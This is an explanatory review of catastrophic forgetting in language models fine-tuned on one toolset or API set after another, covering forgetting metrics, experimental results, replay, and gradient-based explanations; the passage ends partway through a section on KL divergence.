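# Catastrophic forgetting when language models are fine-tuned on successive tools and APIs

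## What does it mean to train a model on tools, and how is forgetting measured?

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier skills when a neural network is trained on something new. It affects large language models, and it becomes a practical problem when developers train them to use tools. A tool, or API, is an outside program (a weather service, a payment system, a database) that the model uses by writing a call, which consists of the tool's name and some arguments. Developers usually teach several tools together, as a toolset. If they later train the same model on a second toolset, its calls to the first can start to fail. A similar problem may arise with databases. PostgreSQL, MySQL and other systems each have their own dialect of the query language SQL, and training a model on one dialect may or may not make it worse at another.

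The term is older than language models. In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network 17 sums that involved adding one, then 17 that involved adding two. According to French's (1999) review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the second set, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

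### One tool call from start to finish

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, walks through a simple case. An application sends the model a question, "What is the weather in Paris?", along with a description of a tool. The description gives a name, `get_weather`, a line on what the tool does, and the arguments it takes, here a location. The model does not answer the question yet. It writes a call:

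`{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Paris"}}`

The application runs the lookup and gets a result, such as 25°C. It then sends the model the question, the description, the call and the result, and the model replies that it is 25°C in Paris today.

This exchange takes at least four skills. The model has to decide that it needs a tool, choose the right one, fill in the arguments, and write the call in a syntax that the application can parse. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) treats the decision as a choice between calling a tool, asking the user a follow-up question, and admitting that the available tools cannot answer. It reports that leading tool-calling models had a lot of room to improve at this. A model can also choose the right tool but fill in the wrong arguments. If a user asks about the weather without naming a place, Claude may ask for one, but according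 to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* it may also guess New York.

These skills can fail separately. In *PluginEval*, Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 3,000 Chinese-language queries and sorted the failures by type. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of wrong arguments (17% of the queries that needed a tool) and the highest rate of missed calls (34%). However, a query with a missed call cannot count as an argument error, so missing more calls lowers the argument-error rate. Among the queries where GPT-5.4 made every required call, about 26% had wrong arguments, against about 21% for Claude Opus 4.6. There is clearer evidence of separate failures in how models decide whether to call a tool. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the fewest necessary calls (14%) but made a wrong call on 29% of the queries designed to elicit one. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 18% of necessary calls but made a wrong call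 on only 19% of those queries.

Most experiments on forgetting report a single accuracy figure, which depends on how the test scores a call. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, parses each call into its structure and compares it with a reference using fixed rules, as *Notation Matters* (2026) describes. This method is inexpensive to run and reproducible, but *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) objects that it combines the correctness of arguments with everything else in one call-success score. If accuracy on an old toolset falls from 80% to 30%, the score alone doesn't show whether the model has forgotten the tools' names, their arguments, or only the old format.

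Counting each type of error separately can reveal changes that a single accuracy figure would hide. In a small student pilot, *Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs*, Reddy B, Chatterjee and Bhatta (2026) trained a model on four groups of APIs in sequence and counted wrong tools, wrong arguments and unparseable outputs. On 440 test examples, keeping earlier calls and results in the prompt cut wrong-tool errors from 102 to 12, but outputs with no parseable call rose from 45 to 101. Some of the wrong-tool errors may have become unparseable outputs, and the pilot had only one run per condition.

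### Fine-tuning, and where knowledge of a tool sits

A language model turns a text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, determine those probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning starts from a model's existing weights and trains them further on example answers. For tool use, each example pairs a prompt $x$ with the desired call $y$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make that call more probable, which means minimising

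$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The sum includes only the examples in the current training set. In sequential fine-tuning, developers train the model on one toolset after another without the earlier data. Once training on toolset B begins, the sum has no terms for toolset A, so the model can get worse at A without any penalty.

How much a model can forget about its tools depends on where that knowledge is stored. In the Paris example, the description is in the prompt, so the model needs only the general skill of reading descriptions and writing calls. OpenAI inserts the descriptions into the system message, the instructions that come before the user's question, where they use up the model's limited context and cost money on every request. The company suggests fine-tuning as one way to shorten them.

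The alternative is to put knowledge of the tool in the model's weights. Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs*, trained models on questions paired with calls such as `ADD(23, 35)`. Without a description to consult, a model has to recall that a tool named `ADD` exists and takes two numbers. Commercial systems mix the two approaches. For example, Anthropic trains Claude on the definitions of some standard tools, such as a command shell and a text editor, while developers describe their own tools in the request.

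A forgetting score therefore means different things in the two settings. A model given the tool's description can stop calling the tool or forget the call format, but it can still read the argument names from the description. Without the description, it can forget those names too.

### Why toolsets arrive one after another

Huang and colleagues point out that moving knowledge out of the model and into tools does not end the need for updates, since existing tools change and new ones appear. For example, a company may launch a product with its own API, a supplier may rename an argument, or a customer may move from one database to another.

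Joint training, the obvious response to forgetting, means going back to the original model and training it on all the toolsets at once, so each new toolset makes the next round of training longer. Suppose that every toolset has $n$ examples and that developers retrain on everything each time one arrives. The first round processes $n$ examples, the second $2n$, and the $k$-th $kn$, for a total of $nk(k+1)/2$. Ten toolsets require processing $55n$ examples, compared with $10n$ for training on each toolset once. *TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that trains language models on eight tasks in sequence, calls retraining from scratch impractical because it takes too much computing and good data is hard to get.

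Their complaint, however, is about rebuilding a whole model. Repeating only the fine-tuning stage costs far less, so cost is not a very strong argument against joint training on a handful of small toolsets. Sometimes joint training is unavailable in practice because the old examples are gone. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) includes this constraint in its definition of the problem, giving the learner little or no access to data from earlier tasks. Researchers still run joint training in experiments as the yardstick for sequential methods.

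### The accuracy matrix

The standard way to record the results comes from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017), which used image classifiers. After each stage of training, the experimenter tests the model on every task, including those it hasn't been trained on yet. The results fill a matrix $R$, in which $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. For tools, each row is a training stage and each column is a toolset. The numbers below are invented, and the top row gives the original model's scores.

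| | Toolset A | Toolset B | Toolset C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| After training on A | 80 | 12 | 9 |
| After training on B | 30 | 85 | 14 |
| After training on C | 10 | 50 | 80 |

The diagonal (80, 85, 80) holds the score on each toolset just after the model has learned it. Below the diagonal is what remains later. With $T$ toolsets, here three, the usual measures are these:

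| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Final average accuracy | mean of the last row | (10 + 50 + 80) / 3 = 46.7 |
| Accuracy just after learning | mean of the diagonal | (80 + 85 + 80) / 3 = 81.7 |
| Backward transfer | mean of $R_{T,j} - R_{j,j}$ over the earlier toolsets | (−70 − 35) / 2 = −52.5 |
| Absolute forgetting | mean drop from the best earlier score | (70 + 35) / 2 = 52.5 points |
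| Relative forgetting | mean drop as a share of the earlier score | (87.5% + 41.2%) / 2 ≈ 64% |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato equate catastrophic forgetting with large negative backward transfer. They set no threshold for "large", so the word "catastrophic" in a paper's title does not indicate a specific amount of forgetting.

In the example, absolute forgetting is backward transfer with the sign reversed. The two differ when later training first helps an old task and then hurts it. Chaudhry and colleagues give the case of a task whose accuracy goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.5 as the model trains on other tasks. Backward transfer compares the last score with the first, a loss of 0.2, while their own measure compares it with the best, a loss of 0.3.

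Papers also calculate backward transfer differently. Wang and colleagues average it over all tasks, including the last one, on which performance has had no chance to drop. Their formula gives −35 instead of −52.5 for the same model in the example. The gap shrinks as the sequence gets longer, but with three or four toolsets it is big enough to distort comparisons between papers.

Final average accuracy should be read alongside the table's diagonal, because a model that scored 46.7 on every toolset from the start and lost nothing would have the same final average as the one in the table. Chaudhry and colleagues call the failure to learn new material intransigence, and measure it as a jointly trained model's score on the newest task minus the sequential model's. If joint training reached 88 on toolset C, the intransigence here would be 8 points. Measuring intransigence helps identify methods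 that forget very little only because they barely let the weights change, and so also learn very little.

Forgetting can be measured in points or as a percentage of the original score. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2019), in *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization*, argue for percentages because a fall from 90 to 80 loses 11% of the original score and a fall from 30 to 20 loses 33%, though both are 10-point drops. Huang and colleagues use a relative measure for tools, and they count any improvement on an old tool as zero so that gains on one cannot offset losses on another.

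But ratios can make a small loss look large when the starting score is low. A fall from 10% to 5% is a relative loss of 50%, twice the 25% loss in a fall from 80% to 60%. Out of a hundred test calls, though, the first fall means five fewer successes and the second means twenty fewer. A relative figure is therefore hard to interpret without the starting score.

### Lost, or never learned?

A low score on a toolset is evidence of forgetting only if the model used to score higher. In the last row of the table, the model scores 10 on toolset A after once scoring 80, so it has forgotten A. Its score of 12 on toolset B after training on A is instead a failure to transfer, because it scored 10 on B before any fine-tuning and training on A did not teach it B. Similarly, if a model trains on one SQL dialect and then does badly on another, that shows forgetting only if someone tested the second dialect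 beforehand and the model did better.

The top row of the matrix therefore matters, because a language model already has skills before the sequence begins. If the original model had scored 40 on toolset B, its score of 12 after training on A would be a real loss. Backward transfer would miss that loss because it only measures changes that occur after the model has trained on B. To capture such losses, Wang and colleagues test general abilities before and after the whole sequence and report the change.

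A score can also fall because the choice has become harder. Kim and colleagues describe an image classifier that learns one class and later a second, similar one. Its accuracy on the first class drops, but it may still recognise that class as well as before and only confuse it with the second. The same can happen with tools. If the first toolset contains a flight search and the second adds a train search, the request "get me to Lyon by noon" now fits both. To control for this, Kim and colleagues use a reference model trained on all the classes, and count only the old examples that the reference model does not mistake for new classes.

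A test can include or exclude confusion between toolsets, depending on which options it offers. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a network that learns handwritten digits in pairs. One test limits the choice to 8 or 9, while the other allows all ten digits, which is much harder. Similarly, the prompt in a tool test can list only toolset A or every tool the model has learned so far. A test with the shorter list will tend to show less forgetting.

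Even when a model's score on a skill truly falls to zero, its weights may still retain some of that skill. French describes a second measure, "savings", which is the time a network needs to relearn the old material. Networks that failed every test of recall could often relearn the material very quickly, although later work found cases of more severe forgetting.

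## How much does a model forget when it learns toolsets one after another?

A model can completely forget how to use a toolset during a single further round of training. Two experiments from spring 2024 document this in the most detail. Their models are now old, but a study from October 2026 found the same result in a newer one. Other experiments have found much milder losses. Except for some results on model size, the evidence below comes from models that learned toolsets one after another. Several of the experiments also tested replay, which mixes some examples from earlier toolsets into the training on a new one.

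### Fifty real APIs in four batches

In *LLMs in the Imaginarium*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) chose 50 working APIs, including a weather forecast, a Google Places search and a football statistics service. To make training data, they had ChatGPT invent requests that each API could answer, try out calls and learn from the responses. GPT-4 then filtered out the invalid examples. After paraphrasing the rest, they had about 140 training examples per API, plus 15 for testing. The training prompts left out the API documentation, so the model had to store every name and argument in its weights.

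The researchers randomly split the APIs into four batches and trained Llama-Flan, a Llama model already tuned on general instructions, on one batch after another. In a second version, they also replayed 10% of the examples for each earlier API, or about 14 per API. An answer counted as correct only if both the API and the arguments were right. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of correct answers without replay, then with it.

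| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | All 50 APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After batch 1 | 80.6 | | | | |
| After batch 2 | 1.7 / 76.1 | 87.7 / 84.1 | | | |
| After batch 3 | 0.0 / 70.6 | 56.9 / 84.1 | 68.9 / 65.6 | | |
| After batch 4 | 0.0 / 65.0 | 38.5 / 88.7 | 25.0 / 66.1 | 71.8 / 70.3 | 34.7 / 72.8 |
| Joint training | 73.3 | 87.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 | 74.1 |

Without replay, accuracy on batch 1 fell from 80.6% to 1.7% after training on one more batch, and then to zero. This took very little training, at most about 60 weight updates per batch, because the model went through the new examples only once, in groups of 64.

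Wang and colleagues conclude that the model forgot tools more severely the earlier it had learned them. Each batch's score did fall over time, but the final scores do not follow the order of training. Batch 3 dropped to 25.0% after one further round, while batch 2 was still at 38.5% after two. The content of the batches probably mattered as well as their age. Batches with similar APIs might interfere with each other either more or less than batches with unrelated ones, and a single random split is not enough to determine which.

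Replay recovered almost all of the loss on average. The final score was 72.8%, 1.3 points below joint training, or about ten answers on the 750 test requests. But the score on batch 1 still fell in every round, from 80.6% to 76.1%, 70.6% and finally 65.0%, while the scores on batches 2 and 3 ended slightly higher than they began.

Some of that drop may not be forgetting. The jointly trained model scored only 73.3% on batch 1, so batch 1 seems to be harder for a model also trained on the other 38 or so APIs. That would account for about 7 of the 15.6 points. The remaining 8 are a real shortfall against joint training and a reason for caution about longer sequences. Batch 1 lost about five points per round with no sign of levelling off, and four rounds are too few to tell where the decline would stop.

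The model largely kept its general abilities. Its scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning, stayed within three points of where they started. However, the researchers added 2,000 general instruction examples to every round, so these scores do not show how training on tool calls alone would have affected those abilities.

### Arithmetic tools and 100% forgetting

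Huang and colleagues used much simpler tools but covered a wide range of model sizes. In experiments from April 2024, they trained models to write calls such as `ADD(23, 35)`. They used six sizes of OPT, a family of open models from 2022, ranging from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The easiest benchmark had four tools, for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, with 8,000 training examples each. A harder one had seven arithmetic tools and more ambiguous questions. A third had four language tools, such as one that judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. They ran every sequence ten times and averaged the results.

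On the four easy tools, the 125M model scored 99.8% on average just after learning each tool, but only 25.0% across all four at the end. A model that kept the last tool perfectly and lost the other three would get the same score. Replay from a buffer of 64 examples per tool, less than 1% of the training data, raised the final score to 99.9%. Results were almost the same on the language tools, where the smallest model ended with 25.4% of its calls correct without replay and 99.2% with it.

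The next table gives the relative forgetting for each model. The column for direct answers shows results for models that learned to write the answer (58) instead of the tool call (`ADD(23, 35)`).

| Model size | Four tools, no replay | Seven tools, no replay | Seven tools, with replay | Seven tasks, direct answers, no replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 100.0% | 70.8% | 1.0% | 39.3% |
| 350M | 100.0% | 85.8% | 0.4% | 55.9% |
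| 1.3B | 100.0% | 77.2% | 0.5% | 36.9% |
| 2.7B | 98.6% | 76.9% | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| 6.7B | 100.0% | 78.7% | 0.5% | 40.6% |
| 13B | 100.0% | 78.4% | 0.5% | 39.5% |

Without replay, the models forgot much more when they learned tool calls than when they learned direct answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the direct answers to every arithmetic task are numbers, whereas tool calls fall into clearly separate categories, one per tool. With direct answers, moving to the next task changes the expected output very little, so a model that overfits to the latest format loses less. With tool calls, a model that overfits to writing `DIV` gets additions wrong even if it copies both numbers correctly.

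The paper presents this only as a possibility. It fits the language benchmark, where two of the four tasks have yes-or-no answers. A model that has learned to answer "yes" on one will sometimes be right on the other, whereas calling the wrong tool will rarely help.

Without replay, the models that learned tool calls also lost more accuracy than those that learned to answer directly. On the seven-task benchmark, the 13B model averaged 99.0% just after learning each tool, compared with 47.2% for direct answers. Both versions ended at about 33%, so the tool version lost most of its advantage. With replay, the tool version finished at 97.7% with 0.5% forgetting, while the direct-answer version finished at 42.4% with 11.8% forgetting.

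Huang and colleagues add that forgetting can be useful when a tool is out of date. But sequential fine-tuning gives developers no control over which tools the model forgets. In these experiments, it forgot the tools it had learned earlier, whether or not anyone still needed them.

### Do larger models forget less?

In the OPT experiments, larger models did not forget less than smaller ones. The four easy tools cannot show much about the effect of size, because nearly every model forgot 100% of them. The seven-tool benchmark is more informative. Its standard errors are about three to five points, and forgetting shows no downward trend from 125M to 13B parameters. The smallest model forgot the least. Models above a billion parameters were also trained at half the learning rate, which should, if anything, have reduced their forgetting.

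Larger models did learn direct answers better in the first place. On the four easy tasks, accuracy just after learning rose from 24.7% for the smallest model to 95.3% for the largest. A larger model may therefore look better at the end of a sequence simply because it started from a higher score.

Evidence from outside tool use is mixed. *TokMem* (Wu, Hao and Mou, 2025) trained three models on up to 1,000 ordinary language tasks in sequence, comparing fine-tuning with its own method, which stores each task in a separate new token and leaves the old tokens unchanged. After ten tasks, the two methods were within a point. After 1,000, fine-tuning trailed by 6.8 points on a 0.5B model, 3.6 on a 3B model and 3.2 on an 8B model. The gap was largest for the smallest model, but that model came from a different family than the other two, so size may not be the reason.

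A study by Luo and colleagues, cited in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), found that larger models instead lost more of their general knowledge and reasoning during continual fine-tuning. There is little evidence about tool learning in models above 13B. *ToolSense* (2026) examined how well models retain knowledge of tools through two stages of training, but it covered only 4B to 12B and left models of 30B and above for future work. We can't assume that today's largest models are immune to forgetting, but nobody has shown that they forget as much as OPT did.

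### The same collapse in a newer model

OPT and the early Llama models are weak by current standards, so repeating the experiments on a better model is valuable. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, and 100 skills from the TaskBench benchmark. Each skill is the use of one tool, and many requests require several skills in the right order. The researchers sorted the skills into five families, such as daily life or language and speech, and trained the model on 1,000 requests from each. During testing, they gave the model only the user's request, without a list or descriptions of the skills.

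After learning the language and speech family, the model got 77.45% of 408 test requests exactly right. When it was then trained on the next family, its score on those requests fell to zero by the eighth weight update and stayed there for the rest of the 20 updates tracked. With two other training procedures, one of them a standard form of reinforcement learning, the score reached zero after 6 and 10 updates.

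Qiu and colleagues then tested what the model had lost by taking a version that scored zero and adding the names of the correct skills to each request, without any arguments or instructions. Its score rose to 69.85%. The names alone were not enough to produce the answer, because the original Qwen3-8B scored zero with the same names, even though it picked the right skill 92.65% of the time. The retrained model must still have been able to fill in the arguments and write the output in the required format. It could no longer work out the right skill from the user's request. Older networks that failed a recall test but relearned quickly showed something similar.

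This test doesn't show whether any of the link between request and skill survived, because naming the skill makes the choice of tool for the model. When the ordinary score first hit zero, the model still got 76.96% right with the names supplied, but further training lowered that to 58.82% within the 20 updates. A developer who caught the problem early could perhaps restore the old tools by listing their names, but this would work less well as training continued.

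Replay again prevented most of the forgetting. A model trained on all five families with replay averaged 69.32% at the end, and it lost an average of only 1.76 points on the four earlier families.

### A milder case: keeping earlier calls in the prompt

Reddy B and colleagues found much less forgetting in their student pilot from May 2026, though they did not test replay. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on four blocks of examples from API-Bank, a collection of dialogues with API calls. They used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights. The model had to write the next call in a dialogue. In one version the prompt left out all earlier calls and their results, and in the other it kept them.

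After the fourth block, the version without earlier calls wrote 39.2% of calls exactly right across all four blocks, and the version with them wrote 56.9%. Keeping the calls led to far fewer wrong-tool errors but more outputs with no parseable call, as the previous section described. Calls to the right tool with wrong or incomplete arguments also fell from 121 to 76.

The scores for each block suggest that the earlier calls helped most with the older ones. On the first three blocks, the model named the right API more often when given these calls (on the second block, 82.7% of the time instead of 62.5%). On the block it had just learned, it did slightly worse with them, at 73.8% instead of 79.4%. Perhaps an earlier call in the dialogue helps the model identify the relevant group of APIs, and it doesn't need that help for the newest group.

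Yet the measured forgetting was slightly higher with the earlier calls, at 13.5 points instead of 10.4. That difference means very little, because the researchers measured forgetting on only 32 examples per block, and the gap is just three answers out of the 96 from the first three blocks. A version that learns more can also forget more and still end with a higher score.

Each version had only one run, so even the larger gain in accuracy needs to be replicated. The better version also had longer prompts, so it trained on 25% more tokens (2.32 million against 1.86 million). Reddy B and colleagues acknowledge that the extra text alone could have helped. Their test scored one call at a time and did not check whether the whole dialogue succeeded.

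### Why do the losses differ so much?

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Tool descriptions in the prompt | Loss without replay | Result with replay | What the model lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | No | Batch 1 fell from 80.6% to 0 | Batch 1 ended at 65.0% | Not reported separately |
| Huang and colleagues, four tools | No | Three of the four tools | 99.9% final average | Probably the choice of tool |
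| Qiu and colleagues | No | One family fell from 77.5% to 0 | Average loss of 1.8 points | First the choice of tool, later also how to use it |
| Reddy B and colleagues | Not stated | Average loss of 10 to 14 points | Not tested | A mix of tool choice, arguments and syntax |

All three total collapses happened without tool descriptions in the prompt, as one would expect if nothing reminds the model that an old tool exists. But the table can't prove that descriptions would have prevented the collapses, because none of these experiments ran the same sequence with and without them. The API-Bank paper does not state whether its prompts described the APIs, so its milder result doesn't help settle the question.

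A zero score is also more likely when the main problem is choosing the tool. A model that only occasionally makes mistakes with arguments will still get some calls right, but if it stops naming an old tool, every call to that tool fails, whatever else it remembers. Wang and colleagues measured syntax, API choice and full correctness separately in their main experiment, where a Llama 2 model trained on all the APIs wrote valid calls 99.2% of the time, chose the right API 94.9% of the time and got everything right 73.3% of the time. For the sequence of four batches, they published only full correctness. Still, the model got all of the roughly 180 test requests for batch 1 wrong, which looks more like a failure to choose the old APIs than repeated mistakes with their arguments.

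The model may also have forgotten less in the pilot because the blocks were similar. Their examples differed, but the paper doesn't say that their APIs were entirely different, and all the calls used the same bracketed syntax. Later blocks may therefore have given the model practice at some of what it had learned earlier. LoRA is a less convincing explanation, since Qiu and colleagues also used it in their main experiments.

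The benefit of replay varies just as widely. In *COLT*, Liu, Shi and Liang (2025) taught a 7B video model ten tools, such as speech recognition and video captioning, in five groups of two. Average forgetting was 35.3 points without replay, and replaying 50 stored examples per tool only reduced it to 27.4. When the model learned the tools one at a time, replay reduced forgetting from 39.7 to 32.7 points. Yet 50 examples out of roughly 4,500 is a slightly larger share than was stored in the buffer that almost eliminated forgetting for the OPT models.

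One difference is that Huang and colleagues trained on a batch of stored examples at every weight update, whereas Liu and colleagues describe combining the stored examples with the new data, where 50 examples could easily be too few to have much effect. The video model's tools were also harder to tell apart than addition and subtraction, since it had to infer from an open-ended request which kind of analysis the user wanted.

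A small replay buffer can be enough to limit forgetting on real toolsets, but the evidence is incomplete. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TInR*, gave each tool its own new token in the model's vocabulary and trained on two toolsets, one after the other. With 50 replayed examples in total, accuracy on the first toolset fell from 60.55% to 58.29%. They did not run the same sequence without replay, so it is unclear how much the replayed examples and the new tokens each contributed to that retention.

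## Why does training on one toolset damage another?

A language model uses the same weights for every tool it calls, so an update that improves its calls to toolset B can also change its calls to toolset A. But shared weights alone don't explain the collapses in the previous section, because one model could hold 50 APIs at once when trained on them jointly. Much of the evidence for the explanations below comes from other tasks, such as recalling facts. Some studies did train models on tools, but only Qiu and colleagues, and Reddy B and colleagues in a student pilot, trained them on groups of tools in succession.

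### What one training step does to the other toolset

The gradient of a loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients for the two toolsets. A training step on toolset B moves the weights a small distance against $g_B$, from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_B$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For a small step, the loss on A changes by

$$L_A(\theta - \eta g_B) - L_A(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

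The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the products. Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_A = (1, 2)$, $g_B = (1, -1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. Then $g_A \cdot g_B = 1 - 2 = -1$, so a training step on B raises the loss on A by about 0.1 while lowering the loss on B by about 0.2. Lowering the first weight would reduce both losses, but lowering the second would reduce the loss on A and raise the loss on B. If the dot product were positive, training on B would improve A as well.

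The formula is least useful right after training on A, when the loss on A is close to a minimum, so $g_A$ and the predicted damage are both close to zero. The actual damage then depends on how steeply the loss curves upwards around the minimum. The loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from the minimum, so ten steps in the same direction do about a hundred times the damage of one. This may partly explain why forgetting can look sudden.

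Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested the limits of this kind of approximation. They trained models on new facts and tracked how much more probable the correct answer to each old question was than the next most likely answer. For small weight changes, the approximation's predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 to 0.998 in models from 0.6B to 14B parameters. But five predictions about which facts a model would forget over a whole run failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one they had validated the approximation on. So the gradient formula explains the direction of a single step well, but it can't forecast the result of training on a whole toolset.

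*Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured gradients in a 3B model trained to reason and call tools at the same time. The reasoning and tool-call gradients were nearly at right angles, while gradients of the same kind pointed in similar directions. The paper concludes that a shared update is a compromise that suits neither skill. According to the formula, however, a step along one gradient does not harm the other skill when the two gradients are at right angles. A step of fixed length halfway between them still gives each skill about 71% of the improvement it would get alone, so the model learns more slowly but does not forget either skill.

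Their behavioural evidence is stronger. On most questions, a model trained on both skills did worse than the separate effects of training on each would predict. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which also trains agents to use tools, cautions that even a negative dot product shows only local interference and does not prove that one skill gets worse as the other improves. Neither study measured the angle between two successive toolsets. There is some reason to expect overlap, since *Continual Tool-Space Extension Learning for Multimodal Agents* (2026) bases its method on directions in the weights that calls to different tools share.

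### Tool names compete for the same place in a call

Every call includes the tool's name, and the probabilities of everything the model could write in that position add up to one. When training on toolset B makes the new names more probable, the old names must become less probable.

The model gives each candidate $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If training could adjust the scores directly, one step on an example with a new tool's name as the correct answer would change them by

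$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,(\mathbf{1}[i = \text{new}] - p_i),$$

where the bracket is 1 for the new name and 0 for all others. The step raises the new name and lowers every other name in proportion to its current probability, so the strongest rival loses the most.

Suppose a model trained on toolset A answers "Will it rain in Lyon tomorrow?" by calling `get_weather` with a probability of 90%. A new tool, `fetch_forecast`, has 5%, and everything else shares the remaining 5%. Toolset B then requires `fetch_forecast` for the same request. With $\eta = 1$, the first training step lowers `get_weather` to 67% and raises `fetch_forecast` to 24%. After the second step, they are at 37% and 55%. A test that checks only the most likely call would now record a failure, although `get_weather` still has more than a third of the probability.

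Real requests differ, so the damage depends on how much of the change carries over from one request to another. In a typical model, the score is a product $z_i = w_i \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the model's internal summary of the text so far and $w_i$ is a stored vector for candidate $i$, its output embedding. If a step on a new request $x_B$ changes only these vectors, the scores on an old request $x_A$ change by

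$$\Delta z_i(x_A) = \eta\,(\mathbf{1}[i = \text{new}] - p_i(x_B))\; h(x_B) \cdot h(x_A).$$

The last factor is large when the model represents the two requests in similar ways. Similar requests that need different calls are therefore the hardest case, because training on one also changes how the model responds to the other, and that change does harm. If they needed the same call, training on one would improve the other. Requests on unrelated subjects should interfere less, but their representations probably still overlap, because in both cases the model is about to write a tool name. That could explain how training on one family of tools can wipe out calls to a very different family.

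Joint training counteracts this by mixing in examples that have the opposite effect, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the two kinds of request. *ToolSense* applies the same idea to tools with nearly identical descriptions, such as two services that generate QR codes. It gives the model a tool's description and has it pick the right tool from five similar candidates. The near-duplicates were chosen based on a judgement about which tools a model is most likely to confuse, not on a measurement of forgetting.

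The student pilot shows that models do lose the API names themselves when they learn groups of tools in succession. Reddy B and colleagues tested a version without earlier calls in the prompt. The model named the right API on the first block 87% of the time just after learning it, but only 64% of the time at the end of training. On the second block, accuracy fell from 85% to 63%. These results fit the competition account, but they don't show whether the newer names replaced the old ones.

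Old names may also never appear in the new data, in which case every training step lowers their scores a little and nothing raises them again. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found this pattern in ordinary text. It froze different parts of models with up to 1.4B parameters and traced forgetting mainly to the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new data. Adam, the usual training algorithm, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so even a tiny gradient can produce a full-sized step. Damping these tiny gradients in the output layer removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven setups, the largest with 12B parameters.

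None of those setups involved tools. Most tool names are made of common word pieces, such as "get" and "weather", which are likely to appear in the new data too. The finding should apply most directly to models that give each tool its own token, like the one in *TInR*.

### Relying on names instead of descriptions

A model can rely on names even when the prompt describes every tool. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the tool and argument names in a test with random strings. The performance of xLAM-1B, a small model trained for tool calls, dropped sharply, even though the descriptions still contained everything it needed.

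They describe several ways this reliance can cause errors. If `fetch_data` queried a database in training, the model may choose a new tool called `fetch_data` for the same kind of request, even if that tool calls an outside service. If `timeout` used to take a whole number of seconds, the model may keep writing `10` for a tool that expects `"10s"`. Even changing the naming style from `get_weather` to `GetWeather` can make a small model less reliable. The first two errors are easy to imagine with successive toolsets, since two suppliers may use the same name for different things.

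Their remedy, function masking, replaces the names of tools and arguments with random strings during training, so the model can't use the names as clues. The same strings appear in the list of available tools and in the correct answer. Function masking also randomises the default values and moves them into the descriptions. To answer correctly, the model has to read the description and copy the name attached to it.

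The clearest comparison is between two 7B models with the same base model, both trained on the same 60,000 examples. Across five tests, the model trained with masking averaged 85.4 out of 100 for choosing the right tool, while the other, xLAM, averaged 72.6. The model trained with masking also had 7,500 extra training examples in which no available tool was suitable, so masking may not account for the whole gain.

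When Lin and colleagues varied the share of masked examples, masking too many slowed learning on the toolset used for training, while more masking helped on a different one. This would be expected if memorising names is a shortcut that works well until the tools change. But they never trained on one toolset after another, so we don't yet know whether masking reduces forgetting. Masking also can't help a model that has no tool descriptions to read.

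### How far the model moves from where it started

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a single quantity that predicts how much a model will forget. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones.

They trained Qwen 2.5 3B separately on mathematics, chemistry questions, and tool use with the ToolAlpaca dataset. A fourth experiment used a robot model. For tool use, they extracted the API calls from the model's output and compared them with the correct ones. They measured forgetting on six general tests of abilities including knowledge, following instructions, and programming. Each method can learn more or less aggressively, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and forgetting.

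Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss on the general tests, while supervised fine-tuning improved it but lowered scores on those tests. On the tool task, supervised fine-tuning preserved some of the older abilities while tool accuracy was modest, but those abilities deteriorated quickly as tool accuracy approached its highest levels. The experiment therefore shows that learning tools can damage other skills, but it did not test whether learning new tools damages old ones.

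The quantity that best predicted forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on prompts $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

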